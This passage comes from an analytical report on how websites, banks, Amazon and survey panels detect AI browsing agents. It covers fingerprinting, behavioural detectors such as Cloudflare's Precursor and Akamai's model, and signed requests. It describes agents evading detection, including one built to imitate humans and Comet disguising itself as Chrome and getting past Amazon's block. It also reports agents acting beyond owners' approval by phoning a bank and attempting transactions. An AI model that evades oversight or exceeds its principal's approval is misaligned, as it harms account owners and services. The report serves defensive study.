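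These results look better for fingerprinting than the FP-Agent experiment, in which Claude and Browser Use were indistinguishable on the same Mac. One possible reason is that a local agent may start a separate browser with its own settings, which a website can detect even on the owner's computer. An agent running as an extension in the owner's existing browser would leave fewer such differences. Fayolle and colleagues also used visits from their own machines to represent ordinary people, so their comparison reflects little of the variety among customers' computers.

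### Forms that reveal new fields

A website can also present situations to which people and agents are likely to respond differently. AgentShield, a defence that Ali, Karim and colleagues presented in 2026, uses forms that change as the visitor fills them in. On a bank's payment form, for example, a field for the company's name might appear when the customer selects "business" as the type of recipient, and a script would measure how long she takes to respond.

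A person has to notice the field, read its label and move her hand. An agent may have to capture the page again, send it to its model and wait for a reply, which could make its response times unusually regular. If its program can find and fill the field without consulting the model again, it could respond far faster than a person can. The agent has to respond to the page wherever it runs, so response times could remain a useful signal even when it runs on the owner's laptop.

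AgentShield also measures how much the pointer moves and how long keys stay down. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* reports the following results from its published logs for agents using their default input.

| Form | Agent sessions flagged | Human sessions flagged | Pointer movements per session, agents | Pointer movements per session, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | 78 of 78 | 0 of 5 | 21 | 110 |
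| New fields appear | 61 of 61 | 0 of 6 | 22 | 175 |

AgentShield also caught every agent on the fixed form, which had no new fields to react to, so detecting these agents did not require timing their reactions. The difference in pointer movement may have been enough. Reaction times might matter more for an agent that moved the pointer as much as a person does. People took 2.2 to 9.0 seconds to respond to a new field, with an average of 4.7, so a single response would often be hard to interpret. Someone using a screen reader or looking away to find an invoice could take much longer.

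The evidence on false alarms is very thin. AgentShield raised none in 11 human sessions, but six of its own researchers produced all of them. The published archive labels eight of the sessions as training data and three as calibration data, which researchers use to adjust a detector after training. All 11 sessions therefore helped build the detector, and none was a held-out test on people new to the system, let alone ordinary customers.

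### New devices and unfamiliar agents

These detectors may work less well elsewhere if they learned to recognise the computers used in each experiment. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* examined this by reanalysing Wang and colleagues' recordings. It reports results as the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector's scores separate two groups without having to choose a threshold.

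To calculate AUC, a researcher compares the score of every agent session with that of every human session. Suppose three human sessions score 10, 30 and 50, and two agent sessions score 40 and 80, with higher scores indicating software. The agent's score is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

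The reanalysis used only signals from the browser and its requests, not typing or pointer movement. When the researchers put no browser configuration in both the training and test data, the AUC was 0.98, meaning that an agent scored higher than a person in about 98 of 100 random pairs. But the seven agents had only ten configurations on seven devices, so a device in the test data could have appeared in training with another configuration. When the researchers held out whole devices, the AUC fell to 0.62. With browser properties alone, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

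Seven devices are too few for a precise estimate, but the size of the fall strongly suggests that the classifier had been recognising individual computers rather than agents. The lower figure is more relevant to a bank, because a classifier trained in a laboratory won't have seen most customers' laptops. Even that figure may be too optimistic if the agent runs in the owner's normal browser, since the agent's sessions and the owner's would have nearly the same properties.

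Checks for contradictions transferred somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.77 on new devices. They look for disagreements within the evidence, such as a request header that names one operating system while the browser's installed fonts suggest another. In the same recordings, fixed rules of this kind found contradictions in 1,954 of 1,983 sessions by the two cloud agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, but in only one of 5,190 sessions by the five local agents and none of the 546 human sessions. These checks could help a bank detect some cloud agents with few false alarms, but they would miss nearly every agent like the five local ones.

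Classifiers also have difficulty with agents absent from their training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from training and tested whether the classifier could recognise its sessions as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite scored as low as 0.38 on a shopping task, meaning the classifier usually rated its sessions as more familiar than those of the models it had been trained on. Seed-2.0-Lite had been the easiest model to identify when the training data included it. A service that recognises today's agents almost perfectly may therefore miss new ones, so it would have to record new products as they appear instead of relying on the classifier to flag them.

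In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, one agent built to imitate people passed every check in the study's combined test, which caught most of the others.

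## Commercial detectors that watch the whole session: Cloudflare and Akamai

Many websites buy bot detection from companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, whose servers receive a visitor's requests before the website does. Both have worked on recognising agents from the kinds of pointer and keyboard traces that proved very revealing in the university experiments.

Cloudflare's Turnstile, a replacement for CAPTCHAs, runs nearly 3 billion times a day, at moments such as login, signup and checkout. Cloudflare saw much less of what visitors did between those moments. In July 2026 it launched Precursor, which collects behavioural data throughout a visit.

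### From a mouse movement to a bot score

Two Cloudflare employees, Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, describe how it works. If the bank used it, the customer's session would go like this:

1. The bank's page passes through Cloudflare's network on its way to her browser, and Cloudflare inserts a script into it. The bank does not have to change its own code.
2. The script records pointer movement, the timing of keystrokes, which part of the page has focus (is ready to receive input) and whether the page is visible or behind another tab. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare Precursor uses continuous behavioral analysis to stop advanced bots* (2026) adds scrolling rhythm and clipboard activity to the list.
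3. At regular intervals, the script sends the latest batch of events to a Cloudflare server.
4. Small programs called evaluators examine the batch. Some compare one kind of event with another. For example, keystrokes should occur only while a text field has focus, and pointer activity should fit the time for which the page was visible.
5. Cloudflare adds the results to a record of the session that carries over from page to page. Refreshing the page does not clear it.
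6. The record raises or lowers the session's bot score. Cloudflare's scale runs from 1 to 99, with low scores for likely automation, and sites often treat anything below 30 as a bot.

The comparisons in step 4 could expose some agents that run in the owner's browser. For example, Anthropic's extension can keep working on a page while the owner is in another tab, and a person cannot click a button on a hidden page.

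The bank decides what to do with the score. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Precursor*, a site can run the product in Monitor mode, which collects signals without acting on them, or in Armed mode, which can change the bot score and withdraw a visitor's clearance, a cookie showing that she has passed a challenge. Cloudflare may then challenge her again mid-session. A site can also require a verified session only on certain pages, such as the checkout. However, the owner could solve the new challenge for her agent, just as she could repeat a login for it.

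Lee and Elmore point out in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that a bot's developer can study a defence that always blocks, as the Instagram services did. Cloudflare therefore plans to choose at random whether to block, challenge or allow suspected software. At a bank, this would make a customer's own agent fail unpredictably. Cloudflare also plans to put useful agents in a queue instead of refusing them.

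### Why a whole visit is harder to fake

Elmore and Wolters argue that software can now look legitimate in short bursts, because it can run in a real browser and pass a single CAPTCHA. Behaving like a person for a whole visit is harder. People often move the pointer in curves because the hand pivots at the wrist. Their hands also tremble slightly, and they need a moment between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. Developers who imitate these traits usually add random noise, which may look plausible in one movement but not over many. In Cloudflare's example, a mouse-automation program repeatedly moves the pointer in straight lines at the same speed and returns it to the same point.

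An imitation that closely follows human movement will probably keep passing as a visit goes on, so watching for longer catches fewer imitations than it would if each minute were an independent test. If the minutes were independent, an imitation that passes as human in 90% of one-minute stretches would get through a ten-minute visit only 35% of the time.

Repeated tests also give real people more chances to trigger a false alarm, although a score that accumulates over the visit can reduce this problem. If the owner and her agent both use the same session, nine minutes of her behaviour might outweigh the one minute in which the agent pays a bill. Elmore and Wolters do not explain how Precursor weighs recent behaviour against earlier behaviour.

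Their argument mainly concerns bots that try to pass as human. The commercial agents in the university experiments made little attempt to do so, but watching the whole session is still useful against them because an agent might not start work until the owner has passed the login challenge.

Publishing how people and bots differ may also help bot designers. InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who expected them to use Cloudflare's description of human mouse movement as a guide.

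### Akamai's model for short sequences

An agent that completes a task in a few clicks produces little data for a detector to accumulate. In a two-part post on identifying agents from mouse telemetry (the pointer events a page reports), Akamai describes a model designed for such short records.

Akamai's researchers compare mouse events to words in a sentence, where a single word reveals little about the writer compared with the pattern of words and pauses. They therefore used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its attention mechanism relates every event in a sequence to every other, so the model can learn from how a click relates to the movement before it, for example, even in a sequence of only a few events. The transformer converts the sequence into an embedding of 64 numbers, which a small neural network then classifies as human or agent.

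To train that second network, Akamai ran Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Chrome extension on its customers' live websites, using standard prompts, and collected 2,190 labelled sequences. All three run in a browser on the user's computer, so the data cover agents working in an owner's browser. The human data came from the same websites, with about 85 human sessions for every agent session. To compensate for the imbalance, Akamai weighted the two classes differently in training and created altered copies of the agent sequences, with added noise, missing features or stretched timing.

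The researchers compared this classifier, which was trained on labelled agents, with three methods that look for unusual cases, including the isolation forest that LinkedIn used. The classifier did much better than all three. This further supports recording commercial agents in advance, though the advantage may be smaller for products that nobody has recorded. The three products Akamai chose made up about 85% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security, another detection company, counted in June 2026. That count leaves out agents that HUMAN Security did not recognise.

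The agent labels are reliable because Akamai ran the agents itself, but the human labels are less certain because live traffic can contain undetected agents. Live traffic does, however, cover a much wider range of people and computers than 56 students or one research laptop. The agents followed set prompts while people did whatever they came to the site to do, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell apart the tasks rather than who was doing them.

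According to Akamai, the people the classifier mistakes for agents tend to open a page, click one link and leave. A bank customer who logs in, opens her latest statement and closes the tab would fit this pattern. The researchers propose adding timing data to the classifier, because agent sessions often have gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events while the agent's model generates the next step. This could help with longer visits, but a visit with a single click has few gaps to measure.

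At the ratio of agents to humans in Akamai's data, nearly half of a detector's alarms would be false even if it caught every agent and flagged only 1% of human sessions.

Akamai calls the model a proof of concept that it intends to develop for production. Any error rate from this work would therefore apply to three agents on selected websites, not to the service Akamai's customers use today.

### Counts without error rates

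Cloudflare has published neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for Precursor. Lee and Elmore instead report that it made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours, across 73,438 of the sites and domains that Cloudflare manages. They also report that sessions often shift from human to agent behaviour and back, which fits the way companies design their agents. But this finding comes from Precursor's own classifications, and Lee and Elmore describe no check against sessions whose operator was known.

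If Cloudflare publishes a false alarm rate, its meaning will depend on whether it is measured per evaluation, per visit or per account. Suppose 100 people each make one visit, Precursor evaluates each visit 20 times, and ten people get one false alarm each. The false alarm rate is then 0.5% per evaluation but 10% per visit. A bank would also want the rate per account over a year, because a customer who visits every week has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

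Cloudflare warns in its documentation that some sites may see more traffic with scores below 30 after they arm Precursor. The increase could occur because Precursor catches more software or because it wrongly flags more people. A bank could study the signals in Monitor mode first, but to calculate Precursor's detection and false-positive rates it would still need sessions of known origin, from its own staff and from test agents.

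Nobody outside the two companies appears to have tested Precursor or Akamai's model. The experiment in which Cloudflare blocked only one of seven agents tested Cloudflare's free controls before Precursor existed.

Evidence from outside a detector can sometimes support its labels. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports an example from Cequence, a company that sells bot detection. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's website. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills, while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version, but the share of this traffic using that version rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. One operator updating many cloud browsers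 at once would explain that jump.

The carrier's case is good evidence that the traffic as a whole was automated, though not that Cequence classified each session correctly. The method depends on a shared fleet of browsers, but local agents run in their owners' browsers, which update at different times.

### Signed requests and silent agents

Even a perfect version of these detectors would show only whether software is operating the session. Elmore and Wolters state that Cloudflare does not tie Precursor's behavioural signals to user accounts, login identities or persistent profiles. Precursor therefore has no profile of the owner, and it cannot identify which person is present or whether the owner allowed an agent.

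Brent Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, uses the term "silent agent" for software that acts through an ordinary browser or customer session without a verifiable identity (Maynard, in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*). Such an agent uses credentials that the customer gave it, so nothing in its requests looks unauthorised. When banks say they cannot tell whether a customer ordered an action, Maynard considers this a real security gap that buying a product will not close on its own.

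Some agents identify themselves to websites through Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one in a directory and keeps the other secret. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, following an internet standard, and the website checks the signature with the published key. A valid signature shows which operator sent the request, so the site can apply a rule to that operator without analysing any mouse movements.

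An agent's name without a signature offers no such assurance. Help Net Security reports that in one week in October, attackers using the name of a popular consumer agent visited an online marketplace's sign-in page 414,210 times to try stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

A valid signature doesn't show that the account's owner permitted the request, because a thief using the same commercial agent as the owner could send requests with equally valid signatures. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that Web Bot Auth proves where a request originates, while separate "Know Your Agent" schemes try to establish who is behind it and why.

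Many agents also do not sign their requests. Maynard lists Meta's Muse and another consumer agent, Instinct, among those that do not. OpenAI's Dots sign their requests when they run in the cloud but not when they use the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their connected computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. A bank that blocks signed agents may therefore cause some of them to switch to the owner's browser, where they do not sign and are harder to recognise. A missing signature is not evidence of an agent, because people do not sign their requests either.

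Maynard and Cequence both recommend setting rules for each type of action instead of for a whole site. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence examined in October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. A bank could allow software on its public pages but ask the account owner to confirm any payment or change of payee, so that it would not have to infer her permission from her agent's behaviour. This approach could fail if the agent can also access the confirmation step.

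### The cost of recording every page

Precursor may reduce the number of CAPTCHAs visitors see, but it collects more data about everyone who visits. CyberInsider describes it as a significant expansion of client-side monitoring because the script goes into every HTML page of a participating site. Unlike a login check, which lasts a few seconds, Precursor also runs while customers read their statements or pause before making a payment.

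Cloudflare says its script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys are pressed, and that websites using Precursor do not see the behavioural signals. These limits reduce the risk that a password or message will leak. But systems such as TypeNet use typing rhythm, among other data, to tell people apart, so the data could help recognise individuals if Cloudflare chose to link sessions. In July 2026, Cloudflare described Precursor's detections as "behavioral and biometric" in its documentation, but a later version omits the phrase.

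Visitors cannot easily check the company's assurances, because Cloudflare obfuscates the script and assembles it anew for each response. This makes the script harder to study for both bot developers and privacy researchers. Cloudflare's scale adds to the concern, since its network covers more than 20% of the web. InfoQ quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who found it alarming that the company was becoming the "arbiter of all things bots".

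A bank that also wanted to know whether the owner was operating the account would have to give up one of these protections. It would need to link each customer's typing and pointer movements to her account and store that data between sessions.

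## Agents found in customers' accounts: US banks and Amazon

In October 2026, Mills reported for Axios that several large US banks had found outside AI agents working in their customers' online accounts. In an interview for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that in many cases customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. The banks had not vetted these agents, and the banks' terms of service forbade the arrangement.

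In other cases, agents appeared to do things the customer had not approved. One phoned a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes such a call as a step towards a task the customer had assigned, and adds that some agents attempted transactions. According to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*, the Axios report does not establish that anyone lost money.

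In this coverage, "unauthorised" can therefore mean either that the customer had approved the agent and only the bank objected, or that the agent went beyond what the customer wanted. A bank that correctly detects an agent paying a bill on the customer's instructions has not found fraud. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that most of the activity was customers sharing their credentials with agents such as Muse and Instinct. He accepted that this might violate the banks' terms but called it "in no way cyberattacks".

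The coverage names five banks and the broker Charles Schwab, but does not link any particular incident to any of them. Their responses are clearer. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* collects most of them from several news reports:

| Institution | Response to outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that try to log in with customers' credentials |
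| Citigroup | Does not let agents log in or make transactions, but allows read-only access through approved data providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to accounts |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking agents, according to Axios's sources |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents, including Meta's Muse, and is developing a read-only connection |

Reports differ on whether Wells Fargo, the fifth bank, is blocking agents. Tom's Hardware lists it among the banks that are, while TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* describes it only as responding to potential threats. Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had observed no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. Morgan Stanley may be blocking agents as a precaution, or its systems may have missed some.

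It is unclear how the banks recognised the agents. The best evidence is from Schwab, whose chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. He also expects a daily report on "how many times we've had to block one of the different agents". This suggests that Schwab recognises particular products, perhaps by the machines they run on (Muse, for example, runs in the cloud). Schwab's count might miss an agent running in the customer's own browser.

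A few dozen blocks a week is a very small number for a broker with millions of customers. Either few customers used these agents or Schwab missed many of the agents, and the number of blocks isn't enough to tell which.

### Detection tools for banks

Companies that sell fraud detection brought out tools for this problem in autumn 2026. BioCatch, which analyses how people behave during banking sessions, launched Agentic AI Risk Essentials (AiRE). The Paypers lists the signals it uses:

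- synthetic input, meaning clicks or text that software generated, and other unusual behaviour;
- the browser's permission profile, such as whether websites may use the location or send notifications;
- agent infrastructure, the machines and networks on which agents run;
- declarations that agents make about themselves.

Synthetic input is the most likely of these signals to expose an undeclared agent in the owner's browser. BioCatch combines these signals with a system that already collects more than 3,000 data points, including keystrokes, mouse activity and touchscreen behaviour.

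Feedzai, which sells software to fight financial crime, added cryptographic device binding to its product in November. In such schemes, the customer's laptop generally holds a secret key, as an agent's operator does in Web Bot Auth. At each login, the bank sends the laptop a random number, the laptop signs it with the key, and the bank checks the signature.

A cloud agent fails this test because it does not have the laptop's key, but an agent in the customer's browser passes because it is using the right laptop. Binding lets a bank see whose device an agent is using. Feedzai's *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026) claims that it lets banks see whom the agent is acting for, but a bank would still need other evidence that the customer had asked for the payment.

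LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which provides data for checking identities and preventing fraud, introduced "Know Your Agent" intelligence. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*, the company wants businesses to establish whom an agent represents, whether it is authorised, and whether its behaviour fits that authorisation, so that they can approve, challenge or reject its action. LexisNexis says one global financial institution used its detection to stop agents from executing sensitive transactions, but the article doesn't report how many agents were missed or how many people were stopped by mistake.

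All three companies published figures, none of which is an error rate for telling agents from people.

| Vendor's claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BioCatch: nearly half of detected agent interactions took place at account opening | Where BioCatch found agents |
| BioCatch: 80% of 1,440 banking leaders said that their institution had encountered attacks using agentic AI | What respondents believed about past attacks |
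| Feedzai: 44% more fraud detected in the riskiest 0.1% of sessions | How well a risk score finds fraud of any kind |
| Feedzai: 6,000 fewer unnecessary authentication challenges per million logins | Extra checks, compared with an unnamed competing technology |
| Feedzai: 41% fewer one-time passcodes by text message | How often banks use one method of authentication |
| LexisNexis: agent traffic grew by more than 750% in the first half of 2026 | Growth in the traffic that LexisNexis classified as agents |

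The 44% figure, which is the easiest to misread, measures the increase in fraud found. Suppose a bank ranks a million sessions by risk and examines the top 1,000 (0.1%). If 100 of them were fraudulent under the old ranking and 144 are under the new one, the bank has found 44% more fraud. It also examines fewer genuine sessions, 856 instead of 900, so the gain need not come with more false positives. But the 144 would include a thief who types by hand and exclude a customer's own agent paying her electricity bill, so the ranking could improve this much without getting any better at recognising agents.

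Feedzai's figure for unnecessary challenges is closer to a false alarm rate, since it covers checks the bank did not need to make. The figure is the difference between Feedzai's technology and the competing one, equal to 0.6% of logins. For example, if the competing technology challenged 2% of logins unnecessarily, Feedzai's would challenge 1.4%. The press release does not include the actual rate for either.

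Some of the concentration at account opening in BioCatch's figure could reflect easier detection rather than heavier use of agents. A person opening an account does not yet have an owner profile at the bank, but the application form has many fields, which give a detector more to measure than a login does.

Growth of 750% means traffic rose to 8.5 times its starting level, but that level may have been very small. LexisNexis may also have become better at recognising agents during those months. Its chief commercial officer, Grayson Clarke, attributes the most recent growth mainly to personal agents, which again suggests that much of what these tools detect is delegated use.

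### Comet in customers' Amazon accounts

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is better documented because it went to court. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), describes how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser, where the user may already be logged in to her account.

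In late 2024, Perplexity placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon. This was probably easier to notice than its later use of Comet, because many buyers sharing a few accounts would produce a clearly unusual pattern of use. With Comet, each order came from the customer's own account and computer.

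According to the letter, Amazon first identified the assistant's activity around early August 2025, although Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. The letter mentions tracing Comet's activity but not the signals Amazon used. Wang and colleagues later found that Comet pasted text and clicked without moving the pointer continuously, but neither the letter nor the opinion indicates whether Amazon measured such behaviour. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself.

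The appeals court accepted that Amazon had initially succeeded in identifying and blocking the assistant. The case is therefore evidence that a retailer can detect an undeclared agent in a customer's own browser, at least for a while. But Amazon may have recognised the Comet browser rather than the assistant. A customer can also use Comet by hand, so blocking the whole browser would stop her too. The declaration Amazon wanted would have shown when the user had activated the agent. Neither document gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

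Perplexity replied that the assistant acted for the user and with her permission. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes the company as saying, "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user." Perplexity distinguished such agents from crawlers and bots, and Customer Experience Dive reports that it compared using one to hiring an assistant. In court, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout.

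Amazon objected to Comet regardless of the customer's wishes. It argued that a service may decide whether to admit agents and needs to know about them to manage security risks. It also said that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method. Perplexity suspected a commercial motive, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon has also launched its own AI agents.

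#### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court had already ruled in 2016 that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

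The appeals court put Chesney's order on hold, then overturned it on 4 August 2026. The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Smith concludes in the opinion that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool. Perplexity received screenshots from her computer and sent back instructions, but on the evidence before the court this was not accessing Amazon's systems. Smith adds that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose users to criminal liability.

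The ruling does not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether Perplexity could control the assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon itself. It also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In September, the court left the ruling in place after Amazon challenged it again, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

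Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The courts have not yet settled whether Amazon can keep Comet out.

In the meantime, the August ruling makes detection more important to Amazon. If Amazon cannot use the anti-hacking law to stop the company behind an agent, it can still enforce its terms against its own customers, but only when it detects that a customer is using one.

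#### The block on Muse

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on a Sunday evening in September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's service. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated the store's conditions of use.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's sessions. This was probably easier than recognising Comet, because Muse runs in the cloud. The popup may also help Meta learn which sessions Amazon can detect, much as immediate blocks helped the companies that automated Instagram accounts.

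Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses them from secure storage. This might protect the password, but a shop or bank would still receive a correct login from software.

### How much detection each policy requires

The banks and Amazon have responded differently to customers letting agents use their accounts, and some of their policies depend much more on accurate detection than others.

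| Policy | Example | What the service must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Block all agents | JPMorgan Chase's block on agents using customers' credentials | Every agent, in every session |
| Admit declared agents | Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves | Agents that do not declare themselves |
| Allow read-only access | Citigroup's approved data providers | Agents that use the ordinary website instead |
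| Ask the owner to confirm | Shopify's rule for agents that buy things | Risky actions, whoever performs them |

A complete ban is the hardest to enforce, because the bank has to recognise local and unfamiliar agents without stopping its customers. Suppose 20 agents and a million people log in during one week. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of people would stop 1,000 customers and catch at most 20 agents. Even if it caught every agent, its false alarm rate would have to be 0.002% or lower to avoid stopping more customers than agents. A bank can avoid most false alarms by blocking only known cloud agents, but it would then miss agents in customers' own browsers.

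A bank that admits declared agents removes part of this task, especially if the agents sign their requests. The number of undeclared agents that remain will depend partly on what the bank lets declared ones do. A customer whose declared agent can pay her bills has little reason to use an undeclared one. But Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself partly so that Amazon could refuse it access, which gave Perplexity a reason not to comply.

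This policy also needs a record of which agent belongs to which customer, because a thief can use a declared agent too. Feedzai proposes recognising returning pairs of customer and agent, so that a bank doesn't have to challenge them each time. That would help less when a customer first tries an agent than after she has used it for months.

#### Read-only access and confirmation

A bank can enforce read-only access without analysing behaviour. The customer logs in at her bank and approves a connection to an outside service. The bank then issues a digital token that lets the service read data such as her balances and transactions. If an agent uses the token to request a payment, the bank's server rejects the request.

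Schwab plans to provide such access through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The protocol does not itself make a connection read-only, so Schwab would have to set and enforce the permissions.

Sacks has also suggested read-only access for banks that want to limit agents. But a customer who wants her agent to pay bills can still give it her password for the ordinary website. The bank must then detect the agent there or accept that some will get through. If it suspects an agent, it could make only that session read-only. A wrongly flagged customer could then still look at her statement, so the bank could tolerate a higher false alarm rate than under a complete ban. However, an agent that the bank missed could still move money, and even a read-only agent could copy private financial records.

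Asking the owner to confirm risky actions is the measure that depends least on detecting agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, requires agents that buy things to include a human review step. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a person should remain involved when money leaves an account. The research firm Datos Insights considers transfers and changes of beneficiary the riskiest actions for agents, so a bank could start by requiring confirmation for those.

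A bank that asks the owner to confirm every payment to a new recipient does not need to know whether she or an agent filled in the form, even if they take turns in one session. It could send the amount and recipient to her phone, which an agent in her browser cannot reach, and wait for her approval. Payments made through the bank's call centre would need the same confirmation, since at least one agent has already phoned a bank.

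A detector could still help by selecting other payments for confirmation. The owner would have to complete one extra check after a false alarm, and the bank's usual fraud protection would still apply to any payment the detector missed. Confirmation would also create a record that the owner had approved the payment, which could be valuable in a dispute because it is still unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, according to TechRadar.

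The broker Robinhood instead limits the damage an agent could do. According to American Banker, its accounts for agents hold separate funds and have set limits and a kill switch, while the customer bears the risk. Robinhood does not have to detect software in these accounts, because they are meant for agents. If a customer also gives an agent the password to her main account, Robinhood would still have to detect the agent there.

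## Survey panels: verified participants who let an agent answer

Survey panels, which supply paid participants for online research, face much the same problem as the banks and Amazon. The panels have published several error rates for the detectors they use against agents, while the banks and Amazon have published none. Prolific, one of the leading panels, checks each new participant's identity document and records a live video selfie. It reports a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 for this technology and says an agent cannot currently open an account without a person present. CloudResearch also matches a selfie to a government document before anyone can take surveys on its Connect panel.

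The owner of a verified panel account can profit by letting software use it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid participants $1.25 for a five-minute survey, and an agent that finished it unattended would have earned its owner the same amount. The owner therefore has a reason to help the agent past any check that needs a person.

A panel's task is simpler than a bank's in one respect, because the panel only has to work out whether the participant gave the answers. A bank may want to admit an agent that the customer has approved, but a researcher who wants a participant's opinion has no use for a program's, even if the participant agreed to it. A survey also tends to produce more evidence than a bill payment, because it can run to many pages and include questions meant to expose software.

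### Help with some answers, or with all of them

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, first released in August 2025) uses "LLM pollution" to mean the involvement of large language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. In partial mediation, a participant uses a model for part of the task, such as translating the instructions or wording an answer. In full delegation, an agent reads the survey and completes it with little or no human involvement. Rilla and colleagues treat these as the ends of a continuum.

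They also describe spillover, in which people behave differently because they expect AI in the study. For example, a participant who suspects that her partner in a game is a chatbot may cooperate less. A detector should pass her, even though her behaviour is no longer quite what the researcher wanted to measure.

Partial mediation resembles a mixed session in which the person carries the software's text across by hand. It leaves different traces from full delegation:

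| Record | Participant takes help with some answers | Agent completes the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | Ordinary typing in some fields, almost none in others | Sometimes none at all |
| Copy and paste | Copies a question, then pastes an answer | Some agents paste their answers, others don't |
| Pointer | Much like other participants' | Few movements, mostly direct |
| Window focus | Leaves the survey for a chatbot and comes back | May never need to leave the survey |

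A single copy or paste is weak evidence. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. Where they allowed pasting, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once. They therefore flagged only people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once for every open question. This rule and participants' own admissions together flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants who took the basic survey and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk.

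Window focus was much less useful. Xu and Malkin tried flagging participants who left the page at least as many times as there were open questions. This agreed with the main rule for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%. They had no independent record of who had used AI, so they could not measure the main rule's errors. That rule would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and wrongly flag someone who copied from the survey and drafted answers in a word processor.

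Xu and Malkin found no sign of browsing agents among these participants, so they ran three agents themselves in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which their rule could detect. Claude's filled in the fields without any keyboard or paste events, as it usually did in the FP-Agent experiment. A long answer with neither kind of event is a clue that an agent entered it, provided that the script recorded other activity and the participant had not blocked the script.

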